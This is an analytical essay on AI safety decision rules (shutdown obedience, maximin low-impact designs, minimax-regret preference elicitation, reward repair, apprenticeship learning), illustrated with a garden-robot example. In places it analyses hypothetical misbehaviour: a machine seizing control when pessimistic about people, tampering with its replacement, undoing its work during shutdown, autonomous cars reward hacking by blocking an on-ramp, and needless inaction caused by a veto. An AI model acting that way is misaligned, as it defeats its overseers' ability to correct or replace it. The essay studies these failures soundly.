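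Benavoli and colleagues propose making obedience to a shutdown command independent of what the robot knows. They use a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and uses the value of the task only to break ties. The robot then obeys however sure it is of U, and the ranking needs neither a prior nor an uncertainty set. Simply adding a bonus for obeying is not enough, because the bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by carrying on, and that potential gain grows with the number of tasks left. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot could not choose between them.

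However, this approach protects the owner less than the waiting robot did. The robot will stop when told to, but the ranking doesn't require it to announce its plans first, so the owner may learn about her files too late to give the order. The approach is also hard to extend from a clear command to a vaguer rule. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that ranks "do not kill" first might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

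## Maximin over candidate utility functions, measured from the status quo

An off switch helps only when someone is there to use it, so a machine that works unattended needs another safeguard. One idea is to limit how much it may change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of "low impact", so that a powerful AI would not change the world extensively even if its goal were bad. An informal proposal from 2015 is meant to achieve the same effect with maximin. The designer collects many utility functions that might describe what people want, sets each to 0 at the status quo, and has the machine choose the plan whose lowest expected score across these functions is highest.

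The proposal resembles a slightly earlier design in Stuart Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015). According to the *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of early work on AI control, Armstrong wanted an agent that does well on one utility function while having little impact on many others. The maximin version instead treats every candidate utility function alike.

### The promise to each candidate

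Write V for the set of candidate functions and O for what the designers tell the machine about the world it is in. The machine chooses the policy π that maximises

min over v in V of E[v | O, π], where E[v | O, inaction] = 0 for every v.

Suppose a machine looks after a garden while the owner is away, and it does not know what the owner wants from the garden. She may want vegetables (v1), room for children to play (v2) or wildlife (v3). Under Plan A, the machine clears an overgrown corner and replants it. Under Plan B, it does some watering and light pruning. The last two columns add a fourth possibility, that she likes the garden untended (v4).

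| Plan | v1 | v2 | v3 | Lowest of three | v4 | Lowest of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and replant | 8 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| B: water and prune | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first three functions, the machine chooses B. The machine can always do nothing, such as leaving the desk untouched, and doing nothing scores 0. Its choice therefore has an expected utility of at least 0 under every candidate function in the set.

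This protects the owner only if her true function matches, or is close to, a candidate in the set or a weighted average of candidates. If some candidate's score for every plan is within 0.2 of the true score, the owner can lose at most 0.2. An owner who cares 70% about vegetables and 30% about wildlife is safe if v1 and v3 are both in the set, because a weighted average of scores that are all at least 0 is also at least 0. The designer therefore has to include the basic things people might care about, but not every way of trading them off. But if no candidate includes quiet on Sundays, the machine will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in the lowest score.

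The promise also holds only relative to O. Suppose a spray is worth 2 in a garden without a pond and −10 in a garden with one, and one garden in ten has a pond. A machine that knows only this expects a gain of 0.8 from spraying, but an owner who knows she has a pond expects a loss of 10. The promise is useful to her only if the machine knows everything relevant that she knows, and nobody can write all of that down.

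### A common zero and a common scale

As the desk example showed, maximin's choice depends on where each set of payoffs has its zero. It also depends on their scale. A person's preferences, even over gambles, don't determine either one, because adding a constant to all the values of her utility function, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change her preferences. Averaging under a prior also requires a common scale, but not a common zero, since adding a constant to one function changes every plan's average by the same amount.

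The choice of zero point determines which plans are acceptable. Suppose the garden's wildlife is recovering from a dry summer and will gain 3 by itself. If the designer sets v3 to 0 at today's garden, instead of at the garden as it would be without the machine, then A scores (8, 6, 2), B scores (2, 1, 4) and inaction scores (0, 0, 3). Maximin now chooses A, which breaks the promise because it reduces the wildlife's recovery from 3 to 2, even though all of A's scores are positive.

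The scale of a utility function does not affect the promise, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss, but it can change which of the acceptable plans wins. Suppose a plan C, planting fruit trees, scores (6, 0.5, 3) on the first three functions. Its lowest score is 0.5 and B's is 1, so B still wins. If the designer had written v2 in units a quarter of the size, B would score (2, 4, 1) and C would score (6, 2, 3), so C would win with a lowest score of 2. The two versions of v2 are equally faithful to an owner who wants room for children.

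The 2015 proposal gives a rule for setting the zero of each utility function but not its scale. An obvious remedy is to divide each function by the best score the machine could achieve on it. With A, B and C all available, B's lowest score is then 0.17 and C's is 0.08, so the machine chooses B. If A becomes impossible, the divisors change, B's lowest score becomes 0.33 and C's becomes 0.5, so the machine chooses C. The availability of A therefore affects the choice between B and C even though the machine would never choose A, which can also happen under minimax regret. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes a related difficulty with utility functions in general when a system has to pursue independent objectives that do not reduce to one another.

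### Which status quo

Even the zero is harder to fix than it looks. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three ways of defining the default world in research on low-impact machines:

- The *initial state* is the world as it was when the machine started. A machine that must keep close to it has a reason to hold back other people and natural change, which Naiff and Goel call interference.
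- *Initial inaction* is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted. This can lead to offsetting, where the machine undoes its earlier effects even when people have since come to rely on them.
- *Future inaction* is the world as it would be if the machine stopped now. For a self-driving car entering a bend, doing nothing means a crash.

The 2015 proposal measures utility relative to immediate shutdown, so if the machine chooses its whole policy once, at the start, the baseline is inaction from the start. Offsetting is less of a problem here than under a penalty on all change, because maximin doesn't penalize leaving a benefit in place. But after raising the wildlife score by 5, the machine can still give up all 5 points for something else without violating its guarantee, because wildlife is then no worse off than if the machine had never run.

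Resetting the zero at every step would protect past gains, but it would also erase past losses and have the same problem as in the car example. If the machine has opened a water pipe to repair it, stopping now would flood the garden, so nearly any plan looks good by comparison. Later reward-learning methods set the zero in other ways, such as by reference features or a demonstrator's performance.

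For a powerful system, the status quo includes whatever people would do next, such as building more AI, and the machine has to estimate how well that would go. Suppose that under one candidate utility function, success would be worth 100, failure 0, and the machine taking control 30. If the machine gives people a 50% chance of success, taking control scores 20 below inaction and the rule forbids it. If it gives them a 20% chance, taking control scores 10 above inaction, and the rule recommends it if the other candidates give similar figures. The proposal acknowledges that this estimate is hard to compute and leaves open what happens when the machine gets it wrong. That is a serious gap, since a low-impact design should not become a high-impact one because the machine is pessimistic about people.

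### The veto problem

The guarantee covers only the functions on the list, so a cautious designer will want a long list. But adding a function can only lower a plan's lowest score or leave it unchanged, while inaction stays at 0. One far-fetched candidate can therefore rule out a plan that is good under all the others. In the garden, adding v4 lowers A's lowest score to −2 and B's to −0.5, so the machine does nothing. Choosing randomly between A and B does not help, since both score below 0 under v4. The machine would still do nothing if B scored only −0.001 under v4.

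In the extreme case, the list contains both some function v and its opposite, −v, and the machine cannot improve on inaction because whatever raises one lowers the other. If the list includes the opposite of every function on it, maximin penalizes any change in their expected values, up or down. Naiff and Goel describe a similar impact measure, which takes the largest change in expected value, in either direction, over a set of utility functions and a set of background facts. By such a measure, giving the owner 8 units of vegetables counts as a large impact. Maximin is more useful when the list includes only one function from each opposite pair, because it then counts only losses, but somebody has to decide which one to include.

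The designer therefore can't avoid the question of values by listing every utility function. Naiff and Goel give an example in which an AI's actions put the Earth slightly off balance and affect the planets' orbits a billion years later. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing all humans is trivial by comparison. A list that included a function for exact planetary positions could block ordinary gardening, so the designer has to judge that people don't care about such functions and leave them out. The rule was supposed to reduce the need for judgments about what people value.

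Other low-impact methods weaken the veto by adding up losses across functions instead of considering only the largest loss. Relative reachability, one of the measures that Naiff and Goel review, averages how much harder an action makes it to reach each possible state, and ignores the states that become easier to reach. A small loss under one function then counts against an action without ruling it out. However, a large enough gain in the task can outweigh a real loss to what the owner cares about.

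### Letting evidence do some of the work

Evidence can also relieve the deadlock, and the machine can use it without a prior over the candidates. An example from the 2015 proposal has two candidate functions, v1 and v2, and three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under v1 and 0 under v2, the second is worth 0 under v1 and 5 under v2, and the third is a compromise worth 3 under both. Without evidence, a machine using maximin chooses the compromise. If it first sees a clue that points to the true function with probability 0.75, following the clue gives an expected score of 0.75 · 5 = 3.75 whichever function is true. This is more than the compromise's 3, so the machine follows the clue. It needs to know only how reliable the clue is under each candidate, which is the kind of information Wald's experimenter had.

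This conflicts with the requirement that the machine know everything its designers know. If O already determines the clue, the clue is equally likely under both functions and the machine learns nothing from it. Securing the promise more completely therefore leaves the machine less to learn later. The proposal offers no way around this that keeps the guarantee intact.

Another addition gives the machine a best guess u at what people want, and has it maximise ε · E[u] plus the lowest score, for some small number ε. Inaction still scores 0, so the chosen plan can't make any candidate lose more than ε times the most that u could gain. Behaviour can change abruptly as ε grows, even though this bound loosens gradually. If u is v1 and all four functions are on the list, plan A scores 8ε − 2 and plan B scores 2ε − 0.5. Both beat inaction once ε exceeds 0.25, but A always scores higher than B from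 there, so the machine goes straight from doing nothing to digging up the corner.

This addition was meant to make the machine stop pursuing u if people pressed a shutdown button, provided it took the press as evidence that u was wrong. Even then, it might not shut down. If it has already lowered some candidate's score in pursuit of u, its best next step may be to raise that score again. It would then be offsetting its earlier actions while people are trying to shut it down, a problem acknowledged in the proposal.

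### A mistaken function, and later correction

Some functions on the list will be mistaken, and people may later build a new system without them. Contrary to one objection, maximin forbids the machine from stopping them or having a mistaken function put into the new system, as long as the new system's own function is on the list. The status quo, where each function is set to 0, already includes people building that system, so interfering would score below 0 by the new system's function.

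The reply is right about plain obstruction. Suppose people have found that the owner wants only vegetables, and will replace the machine in spring with one that ignores wildlife. Reprogramming the replacement to look after wildlife would lower the vegetable score by 3 and raise the wildlife score by 5. Its lowest score is −3, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the machine leaves its replacement alone.

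However, the machine can offset the harm from its interference with a benefit from something else. Suppose it could improve the soil over the winter, which scores 5 for vegetables and 0 for wildlife, so the lowest score is 0. If it also reprograms the replacement, the scores are 2 for vegetables and 5 for wildlife, so the lowest is 2. Maximin therefore selects the second plan, and the owner gets 3 less than she would have from the soil work alone. She is still better off than under inaction, as promised, so the reply limits the damage, but the machine still has an incentive to tamper with its successor.

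It fails entirely if the new system's utility function is missing from the old list of candidates, as its defenders accept. People often correct a system because they discovered something they had forgotten to include, so this exception covers many of the cases that matter.

A second objection is that the machine would work only on a function whose scores are all far below the others. Setting every function to 0 at the status quo solves this, because no function starts out behind. But a function that is hard to improve can still take up most of the machine's time. Suppose the machine has ten hours, and an hour's work adds 1 to the vegetable score or 0.1 to the wildlife score. Maximin equalises the two by spending about 9.1 hours on wildlife, which brings both scores to about 0.9. If wildlife is the mistaken function, about nine-tenths of the work is wasted.

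### A softer minimum

One suggested remedy is a rule that is close to linear at first and approaches maximin as the system's resources grow. A soft minimum has this property. It replaces the lowest score with

−(1/k) · log( average over v of exp(−k · E[v]) ),

where k is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. When k is near 0, this is almost the plain average of the scores, and when k is very large, it is almost the lowest score. With all four functions on the garden list, the machine chooses A for k below about 0.25, B between 0.25 and about 2.7, and inaction above that. Over a wide range, then, the soft minimum overcomes the veto and selects the mild plan.

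The designer does not need to raise k as the system becomes more powerful, because multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying k by ten. With k fixed at 0.2, the machine chooses A at the original stakes, B if every gain and loss is ten times larger, and inaction if they are a hundred times larger. This pattern is sensible because a more powerful machine can do more harm and should be more careful.

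But the remedy no longer guarantees that the owner won't end up worse off, since plan B costs her 0.5 in utility if she likes her garden untended. It also brings back a prior. Near the linear end, the machine treats all the functions on the list as equally probable, so listing ten slightly different versions of "she wants vegetables" makes that preference ten times as probable as one listed once, whereas plain maximin ignores such duplicates. Because the rule becomes maximin at high stakes, a powerful system faces the veto again and spends most of its effort on whichever function is hardest to improve.

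## Minimax regret with questions to the user

The designer of the garden machine had to decide in advance which utility functions belonged on the list. But the owner knows much of what she wants from the garden, and the machine could ask her. Each answer removes candidates from the uncertainty set without anyone having to supply a probability. People tire of questions, so the machine needs a measure, such as regret, of how much worse off its remaining uncertainty could leave her.

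*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) builds on this idea with a method first presented in 2009. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning problem in which a machine sees the current state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Here the person only answers questions and does not act in the environment, so this isn't strictly an assistance game. But her reward function is just as hidden, and she would have trouble writing it down. People struggle to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and an MDP needs a number for every action in every state. They also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a gardener may call an empty seedbed good only because of what will grow in it.

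### The worst case over a set of rewards

Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted for delay, that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then

r · f = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a),

so a policy amounts to a list of frequencies, and its value is linear in the rewards.

The machine knows only that r lies in a set 𝓡 bounded by linear constraints. One constraint might put the reward for weeding between 2 and 5, and another might make it at least as large as the reward for raking. Such limits can come from an expert, from the owner's answers or from her behaviour. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret over the set in three stages:

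- R(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f), the regret of policy f if r is the true reward;
- MR(f) = max over r in 𝓡 of R(f, r), the largest regret of f;
- MMR = min over f of MR(f), the smallest value of that largest regret that any policy can achieve.

Minimax regret (MMR) can be described as a game against an imaginary adversary. The machine picks a policy f, and the adversary replies with the reward function under which f falls furthest short of the best policy. This reward function is called the witness, and g is the best policy under it. The machine picks f to make this shortfall as small as possible. If MMR is 0.3, no policy would beat the machine's by more than 0.3 under any reward function in the set.

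Suppose the owner puts weight w on vegetables and 1 − w on wildlife. The machine can plant the whole plot with vegetables, which scores 1 on vegetables and 0 on wildlife, or with wildflowers, which scores 0 and 1. The plans are worth w and 1 − w to her, respectively. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, each plan has a maximum regret of 1. If the machine instead plants vegetables with probability p, its expected regret is 1 − p at w = 1 and p at w = 0, and no w in between gives an expected regret above the larger of these. Setting p = 0.5 minimizes the maximum expected regret, reducing it to 0.5.

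Now the machine asks whether w is at least 0.5, in effect whether she would rather have vegetables or wildflowers. If she says vegetables, planting them is the best plan for every remaining w, from 0.5 to 1, so the minimax regret falls to 0. Other questions can help much less. If the machine asks whether w is at least 0.9 and she says no, the minimax regret falls only from 0.5 to 0.44.

Under maximin, the useful answer would not have changed the guarantee. Tossing a coin guarantees her an expected value of 0.5 before the question, and no plan guarantees more after her answer, because every plan is worth 0.5 if w is exactly 0.5. A maximin machine could therefore keep tossing the coin after she said she wanted vegetables.

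### One constraint at a time

To find the best policy directly, the machine would have to minimise δ subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward function r in the set 𝓡. There are infinitely many such constraints. Only the corners of 𝓡 matter, but 50 rewards that each lie in an interval produce 2^50 corners, more than a thousand trillion.

Regan and Boutilier therefore start with few or no constraints and add them one at a time. They first solve a master problem to find the best policy against a short list of the adversary's choices. They then solve a subproblem to find which of all the adversary's choices causes this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the policy's maximum regret over the list, they add the choice to the list and repeat both steps. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

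In the garden example, suppose the list is empty and the machine starts with vegetables. The worst case is w = 0, with a regret of 1, so w = 0 is added to the list. The best choice against that case is wildflowers, for which the worst case is w = 1. With both cases on the list, the machine tosses a coin between vegetables and wildflowers, and no other w gives it a regret above 0.5. These two constraints therefore lead to the same choice as the infinite set covering every w.

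The master problem is a linear program, much like the one for solving an ordinary MDP. Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier also tried a shortcut that lets these variables take fractional values. Its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10% on random problems, but it can miss the adversary's best choice. It therefore gives only a lower bound, and a machine that relies on it may underestimate how much the owner could lose.

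### Choosing the next question

The machine asks the user whether r(s, a) is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. Few people could answer this directly, but a standard gamble turns it into a choice between the outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the user's favourite outcome with probability b and their least favourite otherwise. Assigning those two outcomes rewards of 1 and 0 also puts all the candidate reward functions on a common scale, which the 2015 maximin proposal did not provide. However, the designer must already know which outcomes the user likes most and least.

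The simplest way to choose a question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" rule instead multiplies each interval's width by the number of times the machine's policy or the adversary's takes that action, whichever is greater, and asks about the reward with the largest product. Suppose the reward for pruning an old tree has an interval 10 wide, but neither policy prunes it more than 0.1 times. The reward for watering has an interval 2 wide, and the machine waters 3 times. The products are 1 and 6, so the machine asks about watering.

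Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. Using minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the machine had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and had proved its policy optimal after fewer than 100. The intervals still had 68% of their original total length at that point, compared with 16% when the machine always asked about the widest interval. Under the current-solution rule, the machine asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few.

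Maximin policies lost far more value under the true reward than the regret policies did. Except in the earliest stages, they even had lower worst-case values. The minimax regret questions had removed more of the uncertainty that affected the choice.

A larger test, with 90 states and 10 actions, involved a program that divides computing resources between two servers. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the 900 rewards, whereas the questions asked with maximin covered 68%. Regan and Boutilier used the shortcut here, so their figure for minimax regret is a lower bound, but the loss under the true reward also fell almost to zero.

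Servers answer the questions in that application, but two hundred standard gambles would be a lot to ask of a person. The simulated answers were also always correct, whereas a wrong answer permanently removes the user's true preferences from the set. If the owner's w is 0.9 and she misreads the question, the machine plants wildflowers with a calculated regret of 0 and a real regret of 0.8. To guard against smaller mistakes, the machine could take "vegetables" to mean only that w is at least 0.4, but the minimax regret is then 0.17 instead of 0.

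Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. If the user says "I'm not sure", they suggest confining the reward to a narrow band around b. This suits a user who is nearly indifferent, but it would be a mistake with someone whose preferences are incomplete, like the people Benavoli and colleagues describe.

### Listing every policy that could be best

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Maximin is much easier to compute and takes only a pair of linear programs.

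The difficulty comes from the continuous range of rewards, which gives the adversary too many corners of the reward set to choose from. If the designer has a short list of reward functions and the machine may randomise, it can find the best achievable value for each function and then solve one linear program for the policy whose largest shortfall from those values is smallest. Minimax regret over the four utility functions on the garden list would therefore take little computation.

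One way to reduce the work is to list the nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Suppose the garden machine can also plant a mixture that scores 0.8 on both features. Vegetables are best when w is above 0.8, wildflowers when it is below 0.2, and the mixture in between, so all three are nondominated. A careless planting that scores 0.4 on both is never best. The adversary compares the machine's policy with the best one for some reward function, so it never needs to consider the careless planting.

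Solving a small linear program for each policy on this list can replace the slow subproblem. On very small MDPs, this cut the time to compute minimax regret to about a tenth, not counting the time to make the list. To make the list, Regan and Boutilier start with one policy and change its action in one state. If some feasible reward makes the altered policy better than every policy on the list, they add the best policy for that reward. They repeat this until no such change adds a policy.

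The number of states matters much less than the number of unknown reward parameters. With rewards that depended on only two features, raising the number of states from 4 to 64 increased the average list from about 3 policies to 11. With the number of states fixed at 64, more parameters had a far larger effect:

| Unknown reward parameters | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to list them (average) |
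|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, made listing the nondominated policies orders of magnitude faster. Each nondominated policy is optimal over some region of the reward set, and these regions together cover the set. Their algorithm finds the boundaries of one region, then crosses each one to find the policy that is optimal on the other side. The running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, but that number can still be enormous. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier concede that the list is generally so large that it undermines the advantage of using one. They instead use a partial list, adding and removing policies as the user answers questions.

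Another possible shortcut is to treat each uncertain quantity separately. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that step-by-step planning then gives the exact answer when the machine must reach a goal at the lowest cost. But this requires the uncertainties to be independent, and a person's preferences are not. Suppose the machine works on vegetables on Monday and wildlife on Tuesday for a user, and each day's work is worth 1 if it is what she wants. If she cares about only one of the two, the plan's regret is 1 whichever it is. If an adversary could change her preferences overnight, the regret would be 2, the same as for a plan that works only on vegetables, so dividing the time would appear to have no advantage. As a compromise, the paper lets the adversary make changes only every n steps. A larger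 n is more accurate but takes more computation.

### Preparing a few policies in advance

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a decision-maker who will learn the true model just before acting but can prepare only k policies beforehand. For example, a rescue team may be able to train for only a few plans, then choose one after seeing which roads are blocked. There are finitely many possible models, which may differ in how the world behaves as well as in their rewards. The aim is to choose the k policies that minimize the worst-case regret across models, assuming the decision-maker uses the best of the k policies for each model.

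Lutz and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even when k is 1. The result does not contradict the easy linear program for a short list of reward functions, because their policies must be deterministic and the models in their proof differ in their transitions. Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways of dividing the models into k groups and over policies for each group, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. With a single policy and five minutes per problem, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

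Adding a second policy consistently produced the largest drop in regret, and on two benchmarks it removed the regret entirely. This suggests that a machine that can consult its user could reduce regret substantially by asking one question with two possible answers. In the garden example, the machine could prepare a vegetable plan and a wildflower plan and let the owner choose, so it would not need to learn w.

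The pattern need not hold for every problem. When the mixture is also available, it is the best single plan, with a maximum regret of 0.2. No pair of the three plans does better, but all three together reduce the regret to 0. The benchmarks also involve obstacles, wind and repair costs, which somebody can inspect before the work begins. A person's reward function is harder to inspect, although she may recognise the plan she prefers when she sees it.

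### Repairing a reward function

Designers often begin with a single reward function that is roughly right, rather than a range of possible ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a person's preferences to correct such a function. In one of its tests, the designer wants traffic to flow and rewards a fleet of autonomous cars for the average speed on a highway. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other cars can merge.

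Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the original reward. It trains a policy on the current corrected reward and shows the person examples of its behaviour beside examples from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. She says which she prefers, the method updates the correction, and the cycle repeats. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the behaviour she rejected rather than raise the reward of the one she preferred. This suits the common case where a designer has accidentally rewarded something bad.

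A theoretical version of the method also keeps a set of undominated policies, those that could still be best given the answers so far. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would not be informative enough, it compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this version's total regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T if the true reward of a whole course of behaviour is linear in known features. Regret here is summed over the course of learning, and is not the worst case over a set.

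The experiments omit this step. Their rewards are complex and nonlinear, and the correction is a neural network, so it is intractable to consider every such reward consistent with the answers and work out which policies could still be best. The experiments therefore always make the comparison with the reference policy, and the √T bound does not apply to them. Under another theorem, once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But this assumes error-free preferences based on regret, while the simulated preferences in the experiments were noisy and depended on total reward.

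In simulations of traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small gardening task, the simplified method matched or outperformed every competing method by the end, and usually needed fewer preferences. This held when the reference policy was initialised at random. These results, each averaged over three runs, suggest that comparison with a reference policy is a practical source of questions. However, they do not establish a limit on the user's possible loss, and in the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

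### Asking before changing anything

A machine may know its task well and be unsure only about which side effects the user allows. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by features such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is closed. The machine knows that some features are free to change and others are locked, meaning it must not change them. It treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

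To enforce this, the planner gives zero frequency to every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, then finds the best remaining policy. This is in effect a maximin rule, because the machine acts as if the user objects to every change she hasn't approved. As with the long list of utility functions, a single unknown feature can rule out a policy, but here the user can remove that restriction with one answer.

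Zhang and colleagues first find which questions could matter. The machine plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature and notes which ones the plan changes. It then plans again with different combinations of those features off limits, and continues until no new features appear. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It might walk over a carpet, move either of two boxes or open a door, but no plan involves a third box or another door, so it doesn't need to ask about those.

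If the user will answer only one query about k features, the machine chooses it by minimax regret. A query's maximum regret is the most that another query of the same size could have gained over it, given any possible set of features the user allows the machine to change. Suppose a robot can ask about one feature, and its route takes 10 minutes if it crosses a rug, 14 if it goes through a closed door, and 20 if it disturbs nothing. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed opening the door, so the robot takes 20 minutes instead of 14. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids opening it but would have allowed crossing the rug, so the robot takes 20 minutes instead of 10. The maximum regret is 6 minutes for the rug query and 10 for the door query, so the robot asks about the rug.

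This choice ignores how likely each answer is. For example, if 95% of users forbid walking on the rug and 95% allow opening the door, asking about the rug saves half a minute on average, while asking about the door saves 5.7 minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested average performance, but they gave every feature the same probability of permission, so their tests could not show this weakness.

Their main experiment used 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets and at least one safe path. Their algorithm always found the minimax regret query and was much faster than checking every possible query. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when it could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, the choice of query hardly mattered.

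The guarantee doesn't depend on finding the best query. A poor query may leave the robot on the slow route, but the robot still changes nothing without permission. Approximate methods are therefore safer here than in Regan and Boutilier's setting, where underestimating the regret could lead the machine to stop asking too early.

The method still depends on the model having the right features. The user may allow an open door without thinking of the cat that will escape through it, and if the model doesn't include the cat, the robot can't ask about it. The method also uses the initial state as its baseline, so it is less suited to environments that change on their own, a problem Naiff and Goel describe. If the height of the grass is an unknown feature, then even doing nothing breaks the rule as soon as the grass grows.

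### What a question is worth

The machine can use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking questions. If its policy has a maximum regret of δ, perfect knowledge of the reward would gain the user at most δ, so a question is not worth asking if the time and annoyance it causes her outweigh δ. A large δ does not necessarily make more questions worthwhile, because it may come from a reward function that almost nobody has, and a cautious machine could ask many questions just to rule that function out. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the machine needed up to twice as many questions to prove its policy optimal as to find a nearly optimal one, so a user who accepts a small remaining regret can avoid much of the effort.

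In the garden with only vegetables and wildflowers, suppose that asking the owner a question lowers the payoff by c. Asking leaves a regret of c after she answers, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin, so under minimax regret the machine asks whenever c is below 0.5. Under maximin, as in the off-switch game, the machine does not ask if c is positive, because her answer cannot raise the guaranteed payoff.

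The case for asking is even stronger when the machine will do the same job many times, because the owner answers only once but the loss from a wrong guess recurs each time. For the robot on its way to the switch, permission to cross the rug saves 10 minutes per trip. If the owner spends 15 minutes considering the question and says yes, the robot will have saved 20 minutes by the end of the second trip, more than the question took.

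Inaction is worst when every plan changes something the machine hasn't asked about, because the machine then can't do the job at all. Zhang and colleagues study this case in a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their method aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before either finding a safe policy or proving that none exists. If none exists, the user still has to do the job herself or reconsider what she has forbidden, even after answering the questions.

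## Learning from demonstrations by planning for the worst reward they allow

Few people would answer two hundred standard-gamble questions, but many already do the job they want to hand over, and a machine can watch them do it. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A woman who waters her beans every morning may want beans or an excuse to be outdoors. The methods in this section plan for whichever explanation would make the machine perform worst, rather than trying to pick the right one. These are not assistance games in the strict sense, because the person acts as she would if she were alone.

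### Beating the expert whatever she values

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k features, such as a car's speed or whether it is touching another car. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. The value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under π.

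An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. Equal totals give equal value under any weights on the features, so the learner performs about as well as the expert, which means it also performs poorly if the expert does.

Syed and Schapire turn the problem into a game. An imaginary adversary picks the weights, which must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The learner picks ψ, a random mixture of policies, to make its margin over the expert as large as possible:

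v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ],

where μ_E is the expert's list of totals. Suppose the owner of a garden achieves 3 units of vegetables and 3 of wildlife. The machine has a plan A that yields 6 and 2, and a plan B that yields 2 and 6. Either plan alone loses to her if the adversary puts all the weight on its weaker feature. Choosing between them with a coin toss yields 4 and 4 on average, so the machine beats her by 1 under every weighting, and v\* is 1 if it has no other plans.

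The margin v\* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, its value is the same if the adversary must choose the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert's policy.

To find the mixture, Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary planning problem.
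3. Compare the policy's total on each feature with the expert's.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor below 1, which is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, pick one of the T policies at random and follow it from start to finish.

In the garden, A and B tie in the first round. If the machine picks A, it is 3 ahead on vegetables and 1 behind on wildlife, so the weight shifts to wildlife and it picks B in the next round. The weights are then equal again, so the plans keep alternating, and the final mixture uses each half the time.

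With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is, with high probability, at least the expert's value plus v\*, minus a small error. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, k, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it, while the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would grow more than tenfold. Missing features do more harm than extra ones. If the best weighting of the features still misjudges the reward by 0.1 in some state, the guarantee weakens by 0.1 · 2/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.9.

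### What the learner has to know already

The machine in the garden outperformed its owner because its planning assumed that more vegetables and more wildlife are both good. If she instead regards wildlife as a nuisance, with weights of 0.3 on vegetables and −0.7 on wildlife, her own gardening is worth −1.2 to her and the machine's is worth −1.6. The guarantee fails because her true weights were not among those the adversary could choose.

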